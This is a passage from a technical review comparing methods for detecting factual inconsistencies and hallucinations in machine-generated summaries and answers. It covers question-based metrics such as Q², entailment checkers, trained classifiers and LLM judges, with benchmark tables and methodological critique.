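| Original | 0.238 | 0.696 | 0.458 | 0.621 |
| Smaller question generator | 0.198 | 0.601 | 0.403 | 0.601 |
| Smaller question-answering model | 0.293 | 0.709 | 0.416 | 0.602 |
| One question per candidate | 0.265 | 0.700 | 0.435 | 0.576 |

With the smaller models, the gap between faithful and unfaithful responses barely changed for MemNet, but for dodecaDialogue it shrank by 12% with the smaller generator and by 9% with the smaller question-answering model. The paper describes the gap as unaffected. Each average covers only 150 responses, so chance may explain part of any one change, but all six gaps in the lower rows are smaller than the original ones, which makes a real loss likely. Both gaps also narrowed when the metric did not choose from several questions, although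 the paper concludes that choosing doesn't help to separate faithful from unfaithful responses.

The smaller question-answering model raised all the scores, which surprised the researchers. A plausible reason is that it more often answers questions it should leave unanswered. Unfaithful responses gained about 0.05 for both chatbots, while faithful ones gained 0.01 to 0.04. This fits the view that recognising unanswerable questions is the most important part of the answering step. Similarly, when Scialom and colleagues trained QuestEval's model on additional unanswerable questions, the metric's correlation with consistency rose slightly, from 42.5 to 43.7 on SummEval and from 28.5 to 30.4 on QAGS-XSum.

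### Whether the questions show where the error is

A developer may accept an imperfect score if the questions show which detail is wrong. Wang and colleagues argued that QAGS's questions and answers show this, and Honovich and colleagues suggested using those of Q² to highlight suspicious phrases. Neither paper measured how often such highlights would be right.

Kamoi and colleagues tested whether QuestEval and QAFactEval correctly classify each name and noun phrase in a summary as supported or not. They used two datasets of machine-written summaries, CLIFF and GD21, in which people had marked the individual wrong words, and checked the metrics' scores for each phrase against those marks. They compared the metrics with two other methods. The simpler one flags a phrase if it contains a noun, name, number, adjective or pronoun that is missing from the source. The other, DAE, is an entailment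 model that checks each grammatical link between two words.

The table gives the F1 score for finding wrong phrases, counting only phrases that both question-based metrics had actually checked.

| Method | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word matching | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| DAE | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| QAFactEval | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| QuestEval | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

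Simple word matching beat both metrics on all three sets, although its lead over QAFactEval on GD21, which has only 46 test summaries, was not statistically significant. Word matching has an advantage on XSum, where many errors are invented details that don't appear in the source, but it also did better on CNN/DailyMail, where such errors are less common.

The metrics also leave many words unchecked. About 26% of the wrong words, mostly verbs and prepositions, were outside names and noun phrases. The question filter then removed about 30% of QAFactEval's phrases, compared with less than 5% of QuestEval's, because QuestEval often generates several questions per phrase and at least one usually passes.

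Kamoi and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to questions that repeat errors from the summary. In their example, a summary correctly says that someone collects matchbox labels but invents the detail "for the past 15 years". The question about the labels becomes "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A good question-answering model should give no answer, which makes the correct phrase "matchbox labels" look false. The low score is still right for the summary as a whole, because the summary is unfaithful. A metric can therefore score summaries well and still point to the wrong phrases.

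The evidence for this explanation is less consistent than the paper suggests. The table shows how often the metrics correctly accepted a true phrase when the question about it repeated an invented detail and when it did not.

| Metric | Question | GD21 (XSum) | CLIFF (CNN/DailyMail) | CLIFF (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | with invented detail | 7.7% | 65.4% | 63.8% |
| QAFactEval | no inherited error | 29.3% | 92.8% | 65.4% |
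| QuestEval | with invented detail | 3.1% | 93.9% | 30.5% |
| QuestEval | no inherited error | 15.5% | 98.7% | 56.0% |

Inherited details lowered the acceptance rate in every case, but by only 1.6 points for QAFactEval on CLIFF's XSum summaries. On GD21, both metrics rejected most true phrases even when the question was clean. So inheritance is one cause of the poor results, and other weaknesses must account for much of the rest.

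Shorter questions inherit fewer errors but can be too vague. In another of the paper's examples, a summary mentions heavy rain in Cambridgeshire, and the article reports rain in several counties. The model may reasonably answer "Where was there heavy rain?" with "Norfolk and Lincolnshire", which makes the correct "Cambridgeshire" look false.

To test whether better questions would solve the problem, the researchers wrote 2,186 questions by hand for 150 summaries, with short, medium and long versions for each phrase, and ran them through the rest of QAFactEval. The handwritten questions did not locate errors better than the automatically generated ones at any length. Results improved significantly only with an "oracle" that used the correct labels to pick the highest-scoring question for each true phrase and the lowest-scoring one for each false phrase.

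The researchers take this as a sign that most phrases have a question of the right length, even though nobody can know in advance which one it is. But an oracle of this kind would improve the results even if the scores were random. With three random scores per phrase, the highest score of a true phrase would exceed the lowest score of a false phrase with probability

$$1-\frac{3!\,3!}{6!}=0.95$$

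The oracle result is therefore weak evidence that a perfect question exists. The failure of the ordinary human questions is the stronger finding.

### Which of these findings apply to Q²

Q² has two of the same weaknesses as the tested metrics because it also asks only about names and noun phrases and writes its questions from the text that may contain the error. The size of their effect on Q² is less certain. On XSum, QuestEval's shorter questions repeated invented details less often than QAFactEval's (44.8% against 93.1%), and Q²'s generator probably writes short questions too. The 30% loss at the filter may not apply to Q², because it has up to five attempts per candidate, though it requires an exact match. The F1 scores come from news summaries, so they don't estimate performance on chatbot replies.

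*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Q². The source reports that a man who had measles died, that the cause of death was still unknown and that an inquest would open on Tuesday. The summary says that he died of measles and that the inquest has already been opened. For the candidate answer "a man", Q² generated "Who died of measles?" and found no matching answer in the source, so the correct phrase "a man" looked false. For "an inquest", the question presupposed that the man had died of measles and that the inquest had been opened. The source answer matched, so Q² missed the false claim about the inquest.

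Q² accepted one candidate answer out of five, so the summary correctly got a low score. But a developer who highlighted the four rejected phrases would mark "a man" as an error and miss the claim about the inquest. The questions are still useful to someone who reads them next to the source, but they are not reliable enough for automatic highlighting or correction.

### Questions or entailment

Kamoi and colleagues conclude that developers should prefer entailment metrics to QG-QA metrics. Long questions give better scores for whole summaries, as Fabbri and colleagues found. But when a question repeats nearly all of a sentence, the question and its answer together contain the sentence's whole content, so checking whether the source gives the same answer is close to checking whether the source entails the sentence. QG-QA metrics also have to find an answer and compare it with the candidate,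 which adds two steps where mistakes can occur. If the questions don't locate errors either, the researchers see no remaining structural advantage to QG-QA.

The argument is convincing for locating errors but weaker for scoring texts. On GD21, the question-based metrics were worst at finding wrong phrases, yet they beat DAE and word matching at classifying whole summaries. In *TRUE*, Q² did better than end-to-end NLI on dialogue. It also improved an ensemble of NLI metrics, to which it should have added little if questions were only a roundabout form of entailment.

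Cattan and colleagues agree that question-answering metrics inherit errors from their pipelines, and propose much smaller questions. Their method, QASemConsistency, splits a text into question-answer pairs that each link one verb or event noun to one participant or circumstance. For example, the claim that a man died of measles becomes "Who died? A man" and "How someone died? From measles". The source supports only the first pair. An NLI or language model judges whether the source entails each pair.

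This design also avoids the problem of vague questions. Q² uses the source to answer an open question and may get a different correct answer, such as Norfolk instead of Cambridgeshire. An entailment model only checks whether the source supports the given answer, so other correct answers don't matter. The design is partly a concession to Kamoi and colleagues, because it uses questions only to divide the text and relies on entailment for the judgement.

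Crowd workers judged 3,098 such pairs and agreed well with one another (Fleiss' kappa of about 0.7 to 0.8). GPT-4o matched their verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 76 to 82%. People also compared 37 pairs of summaries, judging which was more faithful and by how much. Scores based on GPT-4o's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.54 with these preferences, compared with 0.20 for the older QG-QA approach, but both figures are imprecise because the sample was so small. On 16 pairs of biographies, the older approach had the highest correlation, 0.81, compared with 0.71 for the new method using human verdicts.

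The question format may help. When Cattan and colleagues had a small language model rewrite the question-answer pairs as plain statements, the balanced accuracy of another model, Gemma 2 9B, fell by 3 to 6 points. Chen and colleagues found the opposite in their test of question-answering systems. Errors in the small model's rewriting could explain the difference, so it remains unclear which format is better. Cattan and colleagues' method also doesn't separate adjectives from nouns. If the source mentions a red car and the text a blue one, the pair "What was damaged? John's blue car" mixes a true claim with a false one.

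Other recent designs keep the questions but have a large language model write and answer them. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) generates yes/no questions from a summary and counts an inconsistency whenever the summary and the article lead to different answers. Such questions can cover verbs and negation, which Q² can't cover directly. But a yes/no question usually contains the entire claim, so answering "yes" from the source amounts to judging whether the source entails the claim. Short summaries also provided little material for questions, and the model often copied example questions from the prompt even when they were irrelevant to the summary.

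In *CLATTER*, Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) tested two ways for a language model to check a claim against a source. In one, the model generated questions from the claim, answered them from both the claim and the source, and compared the answers. In the other, it split the claim into parts, looked for evidence for each part, and accepted the claim only if the source supported all of them. Both methods were more accurate than asking the model directly for a verdict. Splitting claims raised accuracy by an average of 3.8 percentage points across four reasoning models, and by about half as much in models without reasoning training.

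## Question answering, and language models as judges

Many chatbots now answer questions using passages retrieved by a search system. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) tested both versions of Q² on such answers. Both did much worse than GPT-4 acting as a judge, and worse than a simple count of shared words. Researchers have since largely turned from QG-QA metrics to language models that judge a text directly, and to smaller models trained for the task.

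### Q² on answers to questions

The study covered Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, four models trained to follow instructions. The questions came from three datasets: one of real Google searches, one of questions that need two Wikipedia passages, and one of questions asked within a conversation. Each model answered 50 questions from each dataset with the relevant passage in its prompt, which gave 600 responses.

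Two graduate students judged whether the passage supported each response fully, partially or not at all, and a third settled disagreements. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. The researchers then dropped 56 responses because the passage was irrelevant to the question. Of the remaining 544, the passage fully supported 85.3%, partially supported 9% and did not support 5.7%. Only fully supported responses counted as faithful, so about 464 were faithful and 80 were not.

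| Metric | What it does | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 as a judge | gives a yes-or-no verdict | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| K-Precision | share of the response's words found in the passage | 0.498 | 0.434 |
| Q² (NLI) | compares answers by NLI | 0.289 | 0.251 |
| Q² (F1) | compares answers by token F1 | 0.287 | 0.245 |
| GPT-3.5 as a judge | gives a yes-or-no verdict | 0.239 | 0.239 |
| FaithCritic | classifier trained on dialogue | 0.113 | 0.092 |
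| K-F1 | token F1 between response and passage | −0.103 | −0.084 |

Q² (NLI) clearly led in the dialogue tests, but here the two versions of Q² are practically tied, possibly because the responses often reuse the passage's wording. When they do, the two answers to a question are usually identical or one is missing, and both versions score those cases the same way.

The correlations make K-Precision look further behind GPT-4 than it was. If a share *p* of the responses is unfaithful, a metric that gives every response a different score can reach a Spearman correlation of at most

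$$\rho_{\max}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

even if it separates the two groups perfectly. Here *p* is 0.147, so the limit is 0.61. Tied scores raise it somewhat, and a yes-or-no judge can reach 1.

AUC is easier to compare with results on other tasks, and it can be roughly estimated from a metric's Spearman and Kendall values, because the gap between them depends on how many of the metric's scores are tied. The estimate is about 0.89 for K-Precision and 0.73 for both versions of Q². GPT-4's AUC would be 0.77 if it flagged as many responses as the annotators did, and 0.87 at most. AUC favours graded scores over yes-or-no verdicts, so these figures don't show that K-Precision is a better judge than GPT-4, but the two were clearly close.

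### Why counting words worked so well

A model that answers from a passage tends to reuse the passage's wording, and an invented detail usually introduces words that aren't in the passage. K-Precision checks every word of the response, including verbs and adjectives, which Q² generates no questions about. In a long, fluent answer that stays close to the passage, K-Precision averages over dozens of words, so a harmless synonym lowers the score only slightly, whereas Q² averages over a few questions, so one mistake by the question-answering model can remove a large part of the score.

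Very short answers cause a different problem for Q². One user asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils. The passage explains that pencils never contained lead, but Flan-T5 answered "1835". Q² takes only the response and the source as input, not the user's question, and it can hardly generate a sensible question about a bare number. It would probably have to fall back on end-to-end NLI, which also needs a full statement. Flan-T5 often gave bare answers. In a separate test on the Google searches, where reference answers average about two words, 41% of its answers matched a reference exactly.

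K-F1 fails because it also measures how much of the passage the response covers. A correct one-word answer from a 100-word passage has a K-Precision of 1 but a K-F1 of 0.02. Long answers therefore get higher K-F1 scores, and they also have more room for unsupported information, which may be why the correlation is negative.

K-Precision has weaknesses too. Like ROUGE, it gives "not" no more weight than any other word. Adlakha and colleagues point out that a model could get a perfect score by copying the whole passage. They also observed that partially supported responses tend to follow the passage closely and change a few details. In one example, GPT-3.5 changed only a few words when it gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as "about 10-15 miles per hour" instead of the passage's 9.9 mph.

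Low K-Precision scores can also be misleading. When the researchers told the models to say "I don't know" if the passages held no answer, Llama-2's refusals often included an explanation. These explanations shared few words with the passages, which lowered its K-Precision. The metric therefore works well only when answers stay close to the source's wording, as was true of word overlap on BEGIN. It would probably fail on PAWS, as token F1 did.

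The researchers also tested metrics of correctness by comparing 1,200 other responses with reference answers. GPT-4 again had the highest correlation with human judgements, 0.67. The best metric that doesn't prompt a language model was the share of the reference's words that appear in the response, at 0.60, compared with 0.47 for token F1. In both tests, an overlap measure worked better when it counted only the share of one text's words found in the other, rather than combining both directions.

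### Training a checker on a language model's labels

Large language models were promising judges in 2023, but running one on every text took a lot of computation. For TrueTeacher, Gekhman and colleagues used one only to label training data. They trained T5 models of five sizes to write summaries in the style of XSum and ran them on CNN/DailyMail articles. FLAN-PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, then labelled each summary as consistent with its article or not.

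This produced about 1.4 million examples without human labels. The smaller summarisers were useful because they made more mistakes. FLAN-PaLM judged 68% of the smallest model's summaries inconsistent, against 14% of the largest model's. The researchers then trained T5-11B on these examples and the Adversarial NLI data. The table compares the trained model with Q² on the summary datasets in *TRUE*, with AUC multiplied by 100.

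| Dataset | Q² | FLAN-PaLM (teacher) | TrueTeacher (student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | 68.7 | 76.0 | 78.1 |
| QAGS-XSum | 70.9 | 88.1 | 89.4 |
| FRANK | 87.8 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| SummEval | 78.8 | 83.7 | 88.5 |
| QAGS-CNN/DailyMail | 83.5 | 85.2 | 89.4 |
| Average | 77.9 | 84.9 | 87.8 |

The rebuilt Q² in *TRUE* also runs on T5-11B, so model size can't explain the ten-point gap. TrueTeacher gains most on QAGS-XSum, one of the two datasets where Q² is weakest.

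The student outperformed a teacher about 50 times its size. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it benefited from specialising in one task and from training on the same kind of articles as the tests used. A smaller experiment with 100,000 training examples supports the second explanation. Adding TrueTeacher's data raised the average AUC from 81.1 to 87.9 on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, but only from 85.0 to 86.0 on summaries of XSum articles.

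### Summaries by newer models

TrueTeacher was less accurate on text by newer systems. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared trained checkers with LLM judges on four human-labelled sets of summaries. AggreFact contains summaries by older systems such as T5, and the other three contain summaries by large language models. The figures are balanced accuracies.

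| Method | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueTeacher (11B) | 77.6 | 61.6 | 57.4 | 53.3 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open (110M) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck (7B) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini as a judge | 82.6 | 83.2 | 75.6 | 63.3 |

The company Vectara trained the checker HHEM, and Bespoke Labs trained Bespoke-MiniCheck. TrueTeacher's score drops by 16 to 20 points on RAGTruth and TofuEval. The score of Q² might also drop on newer texts, because nearly all the evidence on Q² comes from texts by older systems.

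Detectors score low on FaithBench partly by design. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses summaries by ten language models of articles on which five popular detectors often disagreed. Those five included TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, so the selection tends to lower their scores. The cases were also hard for people. When annotators worked independently, their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was sometimes as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.75 for telling faithful summaries from those with clearly unwanted hallucinations.

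Tamber and colleagues raised the score on FaithBench by giving the judge examples. In their method, FaithJudge, a language model sees nine other summaries of the same article with their human annotations, then judges the tenth. With o3-mini, it caught 322 of 396 hallucinated summaries and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones, a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. The best result without examples was 68.8%. The method is useful for comparing new models on a fixed set of articles, but a developer who needs to check a summary of a new article has no such annotations.

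### The current benchmark for checking claims

Most of the recent comparisons use LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims with source documents and human labels. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) released it with ten datasets, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth. The benchmark covers summaries, answers to questions and claims from Wikipedia, and ranks checkers by average balanced accuracy across the datasets.

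*MiniCheck* includes only one QG-QA metric, QAFactEval. Q² is missing from that comparison, from FaithBench and from the tests by Tamber and colleagues. There is little direct evidence of how Q² compares with current judges, apart from the 2025 dialogue test by Kulkarni and colleagues, whose results on BEGIN are doubtful.

The next table gives averages over the ten original datasets, so that results from before and after RAGTruth was added are comparable. The Qwen3 scores come from *HalluGuard* (2025), and the last three rows come from *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

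| Checker | Type | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | QG-QA metric | 66.5 |
| AlignScore | small trained checker | 70.4 |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | small trained checker | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | LLM judge | 76.7 |
| nimble-v4-max | decision model | 78.4 |
| Unnamed frontier model | LLM judge | 78.7 (sample of claims) |
| GauntletScore | combination of three models | 78.7 |

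MiniCheck-FT5 scores eight points higher than QAFactEval, though its 770 million parameters are fewer than those of QAFactEval's components combined. Its developers had GPT-4 write training examples in which verifying the claim requires combining several sentences of a document. Decision models, which companies began releasing in 2026, answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. They held the top five places on the leaderboard in November 2026.

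QAFactEval scored above its average on ClaimVerify, which contains sentences from search engines' answers, with 73.2 against GPT-4's 67.6. It did worst on summaries, with 54.3 on the CNN/DailyMail set. The researchers did not tune its threshold for each dataset, which may have lowered its scores, but they report that the overall results were similar with tuning.

The best scores have risen slowly considering how much language models have improved. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions written by experts, GPT-4 scored 59.2 in 2024, and the leading systems of November 2026 scored between 59.0 and 60.6. Since such different systems score about the same, the limit is more likely to come from the labels or missing context than from weak models.

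Small differences in rank also mean little, because the 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore's average on all 11 datasets is about two points wide, and the top five published systems are within one point of each other. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore, though they finalized their system before the test and released its predictions.

Two checkers with similar balanced accuracy can also make different errors. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the frontier model accepted 79.7% of supported claims and caught 79.5% of unsupported ones, while one of the decision models in GauntletScore accepted 89.5% and caught 67.8%. Their balanced accuracies differ by one point. A developer whose texts are mostly faithful may prefer the more lenient model because it raises fewer false alarms.

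### What remains of the questions

Some developers have kept the structure of the older metrics but replaced the components. *EvalSense* (2026), a toolkit for testing evaluation methods, includes QAGS rebuilt with Llama 3.1 8B. One version uses questions with three possible answers, and another uses open questions and a language model to compare the two answers.

Cho, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Don't Judge*, depart further from the original design with a method called BinEval. A language model first turns the description of a task into a list of requirements, then breaks each requirement into yes/no questions. It groups the questions by quality, such as fluency or factual consistency. A language model answers each question separately for every text, and the score for a quality *d* is the share of "yes" answers:

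$$S_d(x,y)=\frac{1}{|Q_d|}\sum_{q\in Q_d}f(x,y,q)$$

Here *x* is the source, *y* is the text, *Q*_d is the set of questions about that quality, and *f* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

BinEval's questions come from the task, whereas Q² generates its questions from the text being tested. A BinEval question might be "Does the source support every date in the summary?" Such a question can't inherit an error from the text, and BinEval needs no separate step to find and compare answers. But the language model acting as judge has to find the dates and check them itself.

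Wang and colleagues' human ratings for QAGS allow a comparison of three generations of question-based metrics. UniEval, from *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (2022), is a trained model that answers one yes/no question for each quality it rates. The figures are Pearson correlations.

| Metric | Questions | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS (2020) | up to 20, written from the summary | 0.545 | 0.175 |
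| UniEval (2022) | one yes/no question | 0.682 | 0.461 |
| BinEval (2026) | several yes/no questions about the task | 0.665 | 0.543 |

The largest improvement came with UniEval, which asks only one question, so better models and direct judgement probably account for more of the progress than asking many questions does. Each set has fewer than 240 summaries, so the differences between UniEval and BinEval could be due to chance.

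NotesByLex's *Decomposing LLM Judge Scores Into Yes/No Questions* reports that BinEval also had the highest average rank correlation of the metrics tested on these data. It was only narrowly ahead of G-Eval, in which GPT-4 reasons about the text and gives a single score. BinEval did worse than G-Eval at judging relevance, which is harder to split into separate checks. Its scores were less bunched at the top than those of other LLM judges, so they avoid some of the ceiling effect seen in ratings of good systems.

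Averaging can hide a single serious error here, as it does in Q². The QAGS ratings don't expose this problem because they are averages too.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about whether splitting a judgement makes it more accurate. Tang, Laban and Durrett divided claims into single facts and required the source to support all of them. GPT-4's average rose by 0.3 points, while QAFactEval's fell by 1.9 and MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. The method also made checking two to four times as expensive. Eliav and colleagues had found a clear gain from splitting claims, but their models split and judged each claim in one chain of reasoning, where the whole claim was still available to them.

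GauntletScore asks several models closed questions about each part of a claim. It beat two of its three models by 1.7 and 2.2 points over the 11 datasets. Much of that gain came from the CNN/DailyMail summaries, where it caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of those models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. Reading the sentences one at a time often exposed a single wrong detail. But GauntletScore led the frontier model alone by only 0.4 points (confidence interval −0.7 to 1.4). Splitting a claim into parts seems most useful for long texts with one error, and a strong judge may gain little from it.

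### Cost, reproducibility and inspection

*MiniCheck* gives the cost of checking the benchmark's original 13,000 claims at 2024 prices.

| Approach | Cost | Repeatable later? | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Precision | negligible (not measured) | yes | words missing from the source |
| QAFactEval | $1.87 | yes, with the same model files | questions and both answers |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | $0.24 | yes, with the same model files | one score per claim |
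| GPT-4 as a judge | $107 | only while the provider keeps the model | the verdict and any explanation requested |

QAFactEval cost nearly eight times as much as MiniCheck-FT5 and was less accurate, so QG-QA metrics can no longer be justified on price. An NLI model based on an 11-billion-parameter T5 cost $7.39. The rebuilt Q² uses a model of that size for each of its main steps, so it would probably cost several times more. GPT-4 cost over 400 times as much as MiniCheck-FT5. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* warns that checking a response sentence by sentence with GPT-4 could easily cost more than ten times as much as generating it.

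Anyone with the original model files can rerun Q² and get the same scores, provided the order of premise and hypothesis is clear. A hosted language model may change or disappear, and Hobbs and Hinson acknowledge that this may make an exact rerun of their test impossible. Outsiders already can't rerun it because the company keeps its prompts and model names secret. Judges with public weights, such as Qwen3-32B, can still be rerun if a hosted version changes or disappears.

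The prompt also affects an LLM judge's accuracy. In tests by Tamber and colleagues, Qwen-2.5 72B had a balanced accuracy on TofuEval of 68.8% with one prompt and 83.4% with another. A score from an LLM judge therefore means little unless its developers publish both the prompt and the exact model version.

Q² gives more detail about how it reached its score than a trained checker that returns a single number, although its questions often point to the wrong phrase. Asking a language model about each sentence is a simpler way to locate errors. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared models' verdicts with one annotator's labels for 492 sentences from 100 summaries. Qwen3-32B's verdicts differed from the labels on 10 to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B's on up to 29%. If Qwen was wrong in every disagreement and its errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one sentence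 in 41 to 54% of five-sentence summaries. A person would still need to check the flagged sentences against the source.
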